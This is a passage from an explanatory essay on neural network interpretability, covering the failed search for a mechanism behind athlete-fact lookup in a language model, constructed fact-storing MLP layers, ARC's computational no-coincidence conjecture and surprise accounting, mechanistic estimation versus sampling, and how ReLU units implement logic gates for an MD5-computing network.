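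The hypothesis failed three tests. If each neuron works directly from the names, the five layers should not need each other's results, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage. Each athlete's neurons should also matter equally for everything the model knows about that athlete, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only two facts with moderate overlap were the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games.

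The third test measured where the ANDs were computed. It took a neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, subtracted its averages for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added its average for people with neither name. The result is 0 if the neuron just adds up the effects of the two names, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if it acts as an AND gate. By this measure, the neurons that fed the sport directly to a later attention layer had typically computed only about 23% of the effect themselves. Much of the rest came from earlier layers, so there were intermediate values of some kind.

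The second hypothesis was that the first few layers hash the name and the later ones look up the result. Hashing here means scrambling names so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike. This would help because the first and last names arrive added together. A neuron that responds to this sum and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for at least one of Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. After scrambling, a neuron can fire for the first two names without firing for either of the others.

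The team rejected pure hashing, the hypothesis that the early layers only scramble names. If it were true, a probe would find nothing about the sport until the lookup began, and the layers would treat all names alike. But a probe was right about 50% of the time even before the first of the five layers, compared with 33% for guessing, and it improved fairly smoothly from there. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones.

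The trained layers did some scrambling. If a layer only added up the effects of the two names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same midpoint as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The trained layers were mostly 60% to 70% of the way to destroying this relation, while layers with shuffled weights were 20% to 40% of the way. The researchers thought a mixture of hashing and lookup was plausible, but this idea is hard to rule out because so many mixtures are possible.

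They also found a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to others. Given one of each, it responded more to the baseball player about 89% of the time, and disabling it made the model noticeably worse on baseball. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links". The neuron is readable, but it represents part of the answer, so it doesn't explain how the model got from the name to the answer.

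The mechanism remained unexplained. The team estimated they had put six or seven months of full-time work into the project before more or less giving up. They recommended treating such lookups as black boxes and studying how the model uses the facts they return.

### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

After a failed search for intermediate structure, Google DeepMind argues in its fourth post that pure memorisation may involve none of the usual kind.

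The argument divides features into two kinds. A *microfeature* is a very specific description of one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A *macrofeature* is a general property that many examples share, such as "first name is George". The terms are modelled on statistical physics, where a microstate gives the position and speed of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only its temperature, pressure and volume.

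By definition, a pure memorisation task has no macrofeature that helps to determine the answer, because a learner could apply any such feature to new examples. A network may still represent irrelevant macrofeatures. For instance, the athletes' first names remain represented through all five layers, but this doesn't explain much about how the model finds the sport.

The intermediate values that do the work must then be combinations of microfeatures. The team points out that one can always write these combinations down. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it computes

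3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term for every athlete. The neuron is a lookup table, and since adding tables gives another table, so is each layer and the whole network.

A toy example with four names and two neurons shows what this reading provides. Each athlete's name is represented by two arbitrary numbers, u and v. The first neuron computes u − v, the second computes 2v − u, and both replace negative results with 0. The network adds the two outputs and answers "basketball" if the sum is above 2.5 and "baseball" otherwise.

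| Athlete | u, v | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 1, −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | basketball |
| LeBron James | 5, 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | basketball |
| George Brett | 4, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | baseball |
| Aaron Judge | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | baseball |

All four answers are correct. The first neuron is 3 for Duncan, 2 for Brett, 1 for James and 0 for Judge, which puts a baseball player between the two basketball players. The second neuron has the same value for Duncan and Brett. Neither neuron stands for a sport, or for anything else the athletes with high values have in common. The columns were chosen to give the correct sums, much as training adjusts weights until the sums are correct. A fifth athlete with the numbers 6 and 3 would get a sum of 3, and the network would answer "basketball" whatever sport that person played.

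The table describes the network exactly for these four names, and anyone can check every step. But it only restates which answer goes with which name and splits the computation between two columns. The intermediate values have the same kind of local meaning as the words inside SHA-256.

Lookup tables can also describe networks that generalise, as long as the set of inputs is finite. For example, one could describe a neuron in an image classifier by listing its value for every photograph in a collection. But if the high values all belong to photographs with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" is a better description, because it also covers photographs outside the collection. The team argues that pure memorisation has no such better description, so the only explanation is the full list of inputs and outputs.

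### How far does the argument reach?

Learning real facts is rarely pure memorisation. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" is usually right but a learner must memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb. A network that has learned plurals may well have a readable feature for the regular ending, and the argument that there is no useful intermediate description applies only to the exceptions.

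The athletes fall somewhere in between. The probe's 50% accuracy on the names alone shows that the names contain some information about the sport, perhaps through their cultural origin or through surnames that only one famous athlete has. The team thought that such clues could not come close to explaining the model's accuracy. Correlations between facts can also reduce how much a learner has to store. If nearly all the blue points in a data set are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses, storing colour and shape together takes less capacity than storing them separately, even if the learner has to memorise which points are blue.

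Whether a task counts as pure memorisation also depends on which features the learner can use, as with the table of SHA-256 bits. The researchers acknowledge that a network may have to memorise because it cannot access the features it would need.

A more serious gap is that the macrofeatures the team calls irrelevant could determine the answer together even if each is uninformative alone, as the bits in a parity task are. You can find one of 1,500 names in an alphabetical list with at most eleven questions, each asking whether the name comes before or after the middle of what remains. An answer such as "comes after Miller" is a readable intermediate value. It has nothing to do with sport, but the eleven answers together lead to the right entry. A table with arbitrary contents can therefore have an orderly index that a person could follow, even though the last step, from the name to the sport,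 would still be arbitrary.

The remaining argument is mainly that making an index readable to people does not improve a network's performance. A network could give each athlete a neuron, which would be easy to interpret but very wasteful. If many dense, unreadable solutions fit the same facts, there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them.

The team considered the possibility that a computation could be organised without having meaningful intermediate values. Their example is bagging, which combines many weak classifiers by adding up their votes. A thousand independent classifiers that are each right 55% of the time will produce the right majority more than 99% of the time. If the neurons worked like this, "many weak votes" would be a true and fairly simple account of how the lookup is organised, although no single vote would mean much. The team saw no efficient way to search through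 hypotheses of this type, because each one they refuted had many close variants. They also doubted that such an account would have practical uses.

A commenter on *Fact Finding* suggests that models might remember facts as people do, through coincidences. In base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, "VA==" stands for the letter T. A person might remember this by noticing that V, A and T spell VAT, for value added tax. If networks use tricks like that, their lookups would contain meaningful intermediate values, but these would be accidental and very hard to guess.

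The cleanest test is to train a small network on answers that are random by construction, so that no rules of thumb can interfere. *Fact Finding* reported that networks with one or two MLP layers, trained to map pairs of integers to random binary labels, were no easier to interpret than the language model. It referred readers to the fourth post for the details, but two commenters pointed out that they weren't there. The researchers told one commenter privately that they had left the experiments out because the results were uniformly negative. These experiments are probably the most relevant in the project, since they come closest to pure memorisation, but nobody outside the team can check how thoroughly the researchers searched.

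A weakness of the main study, which the team also mentions, is that it examined only 1,500 facts about athletes in five layers with about 50,000 neurons. With over thirty neurons per fact, many different mechanisms could give the same answers. The layers presumably store many other facts in the same neurons, and a pattern that is invisible in a small group of facts might show up in a larger sample.

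### Building a fact store by hand

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford University have since studied the problem by constructing weights rather than analyzing a trained network. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how to calculate weights that make an MLP layer store any chosen list of facts.

In this setup, a fact is a pair of vectors (lists of numbers), such as a key for "France" and a value for "Paris". A network stores the fact if its output for the key matches the value for "Paris" better than it matches any other value. The match is measured by multiplying the output and the value entry by entry and adding up the products.

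Their simplest example shows how weights can hold a table. Each key is an ordered pair of different symbols (i, j), written as a vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. The network has one neuron for each place, and a gate switches off every neuron whose own place doesn't contain a positive number. Suppose the network should return 7 for the pair (2, 3). Only neuron 2 stays on. Its weight is −7 for place 3 and 0 for its own place, so it outputs (−7) × (−1) = 7. Every pair has its own weight, so the weights are the table with the signs reversed.

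For keys of almost any other form, Dugan and colleagues choose the gates at random and then solve for the remaining weights. Each fact gives a linear equation, and the equations have a solution if the network has enough weights. They repeat this for each number the layer should output.

The layer first produces a short code for the value, because producing full-length outputs directly would waste weights. A second matrix then expands the code into a vector that matches the right value. The codes come from multiplying suitable target vectors by a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this kind of random compression usually keeps many vectors distinguishable. For F values that are reasonably spread out, the code's length only needs to grow in proportion to log F.

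The total number of weights then grows in proportion to F log F. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, by the same kind of counting argument that Shannon used for Boolean circuits. Choosing one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, so the weights have to store 10,240 bits for 1,024 arbitrary facts. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which trained language models also stored facts at this rate.

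The constant factor is still large, since the constructed layers in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, needed about twenty times as many weights as layers trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. A one-layer transformer could use the constructed layers only after the researchers removed the connections that let information bypass the layer and froze parts of the attention mechanism, which could otherwise have stored the facts itself.

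A successor by some of the same researchers goes further. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that one can rewrite an MLP layer as a sum over stored examples. If the examples are x₁ to x_F and the layer's outputs for them are y₁ to y_F, then its output for any input z is

(y₁ K(x₁, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z)) / F.

Here K(x, z) measures how similarly the layer's neurons respond to x and z, after a correction for the overlap between examples. The formula is exact, and it seems to show that the network works by comparing the new input with everything it has stored and blending the answers.

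However, the proof doesn't require the network to have memorised those examples. If φ(x) is the list of neuron activations for x, and B is the matrix that turns activations into outputs, then each y is B φ(x). The correction for overlap cancels the examples out of the sum and leaves B φ(z), the ordinary formula for the layer. The same algebra works for examples from outside the training data, and for a network that follows a general rule. Like the lookup-table reading of a neuron, this description is available whatever the layer has learned, so it isn't evidence about what the layer stores.

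The theorem also requires at least as many examples as neurons. Each layer Google DeepMind studied had about 10,000 neurons, so the 1,500 athletes would be too few.

### Is a construction a decomposition?

Lillicrap and Kording asked for a language in which people could write a working network without training it. The Stanford group has come close to this for facts. A page of instructions turns a list of facts into weights, and each stage has a clear purpose. But somebody still has to supply the full list. Lillicrap and Kording expected this division between compact principles and incompressible data.

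A decomposition in the stricter sense also needs intermediate values that mean something on their own. In the small example with pairs of symbols, "the first symbol is 2" is such a value. In the general construction, the gates are random, and each number in the code is a random mixture of the entries of a target vector, with no connection to France, capitals or cities. The complete code stands for "Paris", but by that point the network has already looked up the answer. Google DeepMind's argument therefore still holds for this design, which is orderly but has hardly any intermediate values with a geographical meaning.

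The construction does weaken the team's doubts that such an account would be useful. It explains why a layer of a given size can store only a limited number of facts, and why values with similar vectors are harder to store together. Garcia and colleagues also show how to edit facts by replacing a whole layer. They trained a one-layer transformer on made-up sentences about books and their authors, with the facts in a separate MLP layer, and then swapped in a layer that stored a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, their method scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method, on a measure that combines accuracy on the new facts, on the unchanged facts and on rephrased questions. The layers in this test were trained by ordinary gradient descent, and the edit didn't require understanding their neurons.

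We don't yet know whether language models store facts in a similar way. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needs six to ten times as many weights as a trained layer, so training must produce a more compact solution. They analyzed layers inside a one-layer transformer, while the lookup in Pythia was spread over five layers that depended on each other. They leave extending the analysis to pretrained models for future work.

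Other computations in a language model may be less diffuse than this lookup. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, small sets of neurons may often be enough to trace a circuit, and the athlete lookup seems more like a hard case than a typical one. But a small set of neurons may still be hard to interpret.

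Google DeepMind's advice to leave fact lookup unexplained makes sense only if little is lost by doing so. The team expects most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in later layers, which use the facts after early layers have retrieved them. A commenter on *Fact Finding* similarly hopes that researchers could recognise a dangerous capability from the circuits that build on facts, without knowing how the model stores them. The team acknowledges that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that they have found every fact a layer adds. Measuring how much of the model's performance the known facts account for would help. But if a layer stored something unusual about one name, it would barely affect an average over ordinary text, and a researcher who never tried that name could easily miss it.

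## The view that every surprising behaviour has an explanation, readable or not

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, thinks even a computation like the athlete lookup must have an explanation, though people may be unable to read it. A trained network makes much smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights. ARC regards this as a surprising mathematical fact and believes every such fact has a reason.

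The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is the fullest statement of this position. ARC wants to explain the whole network, so it can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as the common one that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. It also doesn't require the explanation to be understandable to people, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be. Instead, an algorithm would use the explanation to answer specific questions, such as how often the network would do something catastrophic.

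This view rests on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers proposed it while asking why mathematicians often believe statements nobody has proved. For example, they believe every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect somebody to be able to find out why.

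A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader asked whether Gowers's principle was just the problem of induction, and a reply explained the difference. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would lead us to expect the same of later digits. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might apply only to the first million.

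### A conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits

The word "reason" makes the principle too vague to test, so in 2023 ARC formulated a precise version for reversible Boolean circuits. In these, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can always work out the input from the output. An ordinary XOR gate is not reversible, because the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 both give 1. A gate that takes x and y and outputs x and XOR(x, y) is reversible, because the XOR of its two outputs is y.

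ARC considers reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

A random permutation of the strings would almost never have property P. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. Each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros, and these chances are nearly independent. The chance that none of the inputs does so is therefore about

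(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The last step uses the fact that (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e when N is large. Here N is 2^n, and the exponent is N × N.

With n = 10, the strings are 30 bits long, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking the rule, so we would expect about 1,024 violations. The chance of none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445).

Even this is too large to rule out luck, because there are so many circuits. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n three-bit gates, which allows about 10^6,400 different circuits when n = 10. If each behaved like a random permutation, a huge number would have property P by chance. But as n grows, the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits increases. With n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits and each has a chance of about 10^(−455,000), so we wouldn't expect any to have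 P by luck.

Large circuits with property P do exist, such as the one that flips every bit, so they presumably have some special structure. According to the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a short message can always point this structure out. More precisely, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of bits called the advice. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. V also meets two conditions:

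- For every C with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

V resembles a program that checks proofs, but it is less strict. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits then don't affect whether an input breaks the rule, so only 2^n cases matter, and the chance that none of them breaks it is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have property P, and since it can't distinguish them from the rest, it will also accept some that lack the property.

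The conjecture uses the 99% figure because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. A single bad input shows that a circuit lacks property P, but to show that a circuit has it, there may be no general method much better than checking all 2^(2n) inputs.

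A general method for certifying property P could also certify that a Boolean circuit never outputs 1. For any Boolean circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Certifying this about D is among the hardest problems in coNP, so short certificates for it would give short certificates for every other problem in coNP.

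ARC also thinks that NP and coNP differ, but the task is much easier for a verifier that is allowed to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits. It can accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one with an odd mixture of gates, without deciding whether the circuit has property P.

ARC dropped two earlier versions of the conjecture. The first was about Boolean circuits that take n bits and always output 1. This behaviour turned out to be unremarkable, because many natural ways of generating random Boolean circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output. A verifier could also do without advice by trying a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. The second version was about circuits that take 2n bits and never output a string of n zeros. Sampling can't settle that, since inputs that give all zeros may be too rare to find, but the random circuits were still not random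 enough. Deep random reversible circuits do seem to behave like random permutations, though nobody has proved it.

### Reasons to doubt the conjecture

A commenter objected, much as Wolfram might, that some facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, a cellular automaton may stop after exactly 100 steps simply because its rule produces that result. Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, replied that the principle isn't meant to cover such cases. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and there is no need to look for a reason. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than expected by chance.

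ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The notes *refuting NCP* take a middle position, that the principle should hold for "dumb reasons" in systems that are roughly "compressible", but not in general. If so, the principle might still hold for trained networks, although their explanations could be less interesting than ARC hopes.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption about how problems can be translated into each other, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which 99% is replaced by any figure below 100%. The verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted share of errors shrinks, so the argument does not lead to NP = coNP. The paper's author is inclined to think that the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible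 to them, and that they saw no clear reason to accept the extra assumption.

Disproving the conjecture would be very difficult, however. The conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so a disproof would show that they differ. That would also settle P versus NP, the famous open problem of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

Another commenter thought that nobody could ever prove a counterexample, because a proof that every circuit in some family has property P could itself serve as the advice. Neyman, also at ARC, answered that this rules out only counterexamples someone can write down. A proof might show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

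Neyman also reports that ARC randomly generated small reversible circuits with property P and could immediately see why they had it. This is encouraging, but a small circuit has too few parts for the reason to be very complicated.

ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change research direction, if the conjecture proved false. It would first want to check that the failure had something to do with explanations, because a conjecture this specific could be false for a technical reason. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever verifier that relies on sampling, in which case ARC would revise it.

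### Surprise accounting

Besides its conjecture that an explanation exists, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method of scoring explanations, which it describes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and it revises its estimate when someone points out more. It does this instead of scoring by the length of a proof because a proof about a network has to bound every possible interaction between its parts, including those that make no difference in practice.

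*Surprise accounting* measures how much remains unexplained. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin amount to ten bits. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts how many things in the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

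ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves each take all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks fairly random, yet it outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations.

| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
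| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives 1 three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates raises the chance of a 1 to about 78%, but checking the pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the surprise by barely more than that.

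Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the two patterns together make one half compute the opposite of the other. One of the two results is always 1, so the final OR always outputs 1.

This method also gives a definite answer for lookup tables. If a network memorises 1,500 labels set by coin tosses, its success has a surprise of 1,500 bits. Listing the stored labels moves those bits from one part of the total to the other without reducing it. But no other explanation is likely to do better, and if none does, ARC accepts the lookup table as good enough. ARC therefore agrees with Google DeepMind about pure memorisation.

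If a Boolean circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that one can do no better than to treat its output as random. ARC doesn't claim that the function has a hidden meaning. Output that looks random is not a coincidence, so Gowers's principle doesn't require a reason for it. But if the output started with a zero 60% of the time, ARC would expect there to be a reason.

### Competing with random sampling

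More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued a goal that is easier to measure. The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes to match or beat this method by analysing the network's structure.

Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition is met by one output in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophic output is about 10^(−18). Random sampling would take around 10^18 runs to find one, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately.

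ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows deductively from the structure of the system. For example, in the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with random bits as inputs, each inner AND has a 1/4 chance of giving 1. Treating them as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the whole formula gives 1. The correct answer is 1/8, because all three bits must be 1. Anyone who notices that the two inner ANDs share x₂ can correct the estimate without running the formula on any input.

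Other discrepancies are just luck. Suppose a Boolean circuit takes 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten. There may be no reason why the share is 49% and not 50%. But a person who knows which ten bits matter can check all the settings, while a person sampling random inputs would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference.

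ARC generalises from such cases to the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that performs at least as well as sampling when it receives the weights and a suitable explanation. The explanation can be as long as the weights, up to a constant factor, and just as incomprehensible to people. For any tolerance ε, the estimator may take roughly as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error must be at most

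ε² × (variance of the network's output),

which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a requirement that ARC has not yet defined formally.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its average error across contexts only has to match that of sampling. If there are many contexts, an explanation of limited length can't list all the answers.

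The principle would be of little use if nobody could find the explanation, as might happen with an obfuscated program. ARC therefore also proposes a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. This algorithm could track the structure as it develops, so it would not have to recover it from the finished weights.

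In 2025, ARC reported mechanistic methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them on any input.

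Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations in each layer in turn. It describes these distributions with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much activations vary and how strongly pairs of them vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell-shaped distribution. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

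Wu and colleagues prove that, in networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, this method can reach a given accuracy about n times as fast as sampling. The proof holds for large n, sufficiently small target errors and polynomial activation functions. They also tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most orders did worse than sampling.

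The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated some probabilities to within 30% even though they were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with the same amount of computation. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

A network with random weights is about as unstructured as a network can be, yet the cumulants predict its average output. They don't predict its output for a particular input or divide the computation into meaningful steps. An explanation in ARC's sense can therefore exist for a network that has no useful decomposition.

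Wu and colleagues repeat ARC's broader conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given information about how the parameters came about. They call the conjecture bold because it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. ARC is offering at least $100,000 in contest prizes for improvements on its methods for random networks, as described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

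### From random systems to trained networks

Interpretability researchers want to explain trained networks, not random Boolean circuits or random networks. A commenter on the no-coincidence conjecture suggested that ARC either show that the conjecture implies the claim about trained networks or state a version in which the surprising property is a language model's low error. ARC has no proof of that implication. Its beliefs about networks and circuits both come from Gowers's principle, so a disproof of the conjecture would count against the principle, but a proof would leave the case of networks open.

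Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, bring the conjecture somewhat closer to practice by replacing random circuits with random neural networks. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they find that the networks behave like random functions exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over a bell-shaped distribution of inputs. The usual activation function has a positive average, so it fails this condition. A network may also have to be exponentially wide for its outputs to be close enough to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true.

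A language model's low error depends on memorising a vast number of regularities, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". ARC's researchers expect that an explanation of that low error would have to include these regularities too. Such an explanation could help to estimate the network's error, but it wouldn't contain the readable steps that Google DeepMind's team looked for.

ARC compares its result for random networks to the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low orders will miss them.

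One idea is to look for a shorter program that generates the weights, on the assumption that any structure makes them compressible. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a cryptographic one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would not reveal it.

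ARC has also tried its methods on small trained networks, which it published in *AlgZoo*. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest network ARC analyses for this task has ten weights and reads two numbers, a and then b, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC constructed a version that is always right. One neuron ends up with b − a and the other with a − b, each only if the value is positive, and the network picks its answer according to which neuron is active.

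The trained network does almost the same thing and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, of which 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within about one part in 2,000. ARC thinks training probably needed about 40 bits of selection to find such weights. If so, the explanation leaves nothing unexplained, which is ARC's criterion for full understanding.

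ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its neurons have readable roles. For example, one approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC extended this idea to build its own network with 22 neurons, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in its own design. ARC can't yet estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling, and says this would be a major breakthrough.

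## Whether a network can compute a hash function: the MD5 network

The small networks that ARC struggled to explain do simple things, but a network can also carry out a computation that people designed to look random. Jane Street, a trading firm, built a network that computes the hash function MD5 and published it with its weights as a puzzle. Nobody trained this network, so it isn't evidence about what training produces, but it shows that a network can represent a hash function. The record of how one person solved the puzzle also shows what such a computation looks like to someone who has all the weights but hasn't been told what they do.

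### Logic gates from ReLU units

Researchers call the usual activation function ReLU, so ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs that are 0 or 1, Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds the basic gates from single units:

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x NOR y = ReLU(1 − x − y).

NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and applying NOT to it gives OR.

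No single unit can compute XOR. Whatever the weights, a unit's sums for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 add up to the same total as its sums for 0, 1 and 1, 0. XOR would need a total of 0 or less from the equal inputs and exactly 2 from the unequal ones. Two units are enough, however, as the cryptographer Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, shows:

x XOR y = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

If the inputs are equal, both terms are 0. If they differ, one difference is 1 and the other is −1, so the result is 1.

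Adding two bits takes only one more unit. The result has a sum bit, which is x XOR y, and a carry bit, which is x AND y. One layer of three units can supply both:

| Unit | Weight on x | Weight on y | Bias | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 0 | sum bit |
| Q | −1 | 1 | 0 | sum bit |
| R | 1 | 1 | −1 | carry bit |

For 1 + 1, units P and Q give 0 and unit R gives 1. The sum bit is 0 and the carry is 1, so the result is binary 10, or two.

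In longer numbers, each column must also add the carry from the previous column. To do this, Bates joins two of these adders and combines their carries with an OR. A chain of thirty-two such columns adds two 32-bit words, and ignoring the last carry gives the addition that hash functions use. Rotating a word is easier, because it only requires connecting each bit to a different position in the next layer.

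Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove that one can turn any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network by replacing each gate with a small ReLU network and connecting these in the same pattern as the gates. On a digital computer, the resulting network computes exactly the same function as the circuit, and its number of neurons grows with the number of gates. The number of layers doesn't grow much. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses a similar replacement for threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough, and this only doubles the depth.

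Kratsios and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can represent any function on numbers of limited precision. But that network is a lookup table with a separate spike for every possible input, and they describe its worst-case size as wildly infeasible. The result about gates is the useful one here because hash functions have small Boolean circuits by design.

Depth is more of an obstacle. Later steps of a hash function depend on earlier ones, so a direct translation needs many layers, and the MD5 network has 2,721. Large language models have around a hundred, so this construction would not fit in a single pass through one. Bates cites results showing that transformers can get around a fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps as text, but then the hash's intermediate values would be readable in that text.

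### What the last two layers do

Jane Street gave solvers the network, one sample input ("vegetable dog", which produces 0) and a hint to start with the last two layers. Almost every other input also produces 0, so the obvious guess was that solvers had to find one that doesn't.

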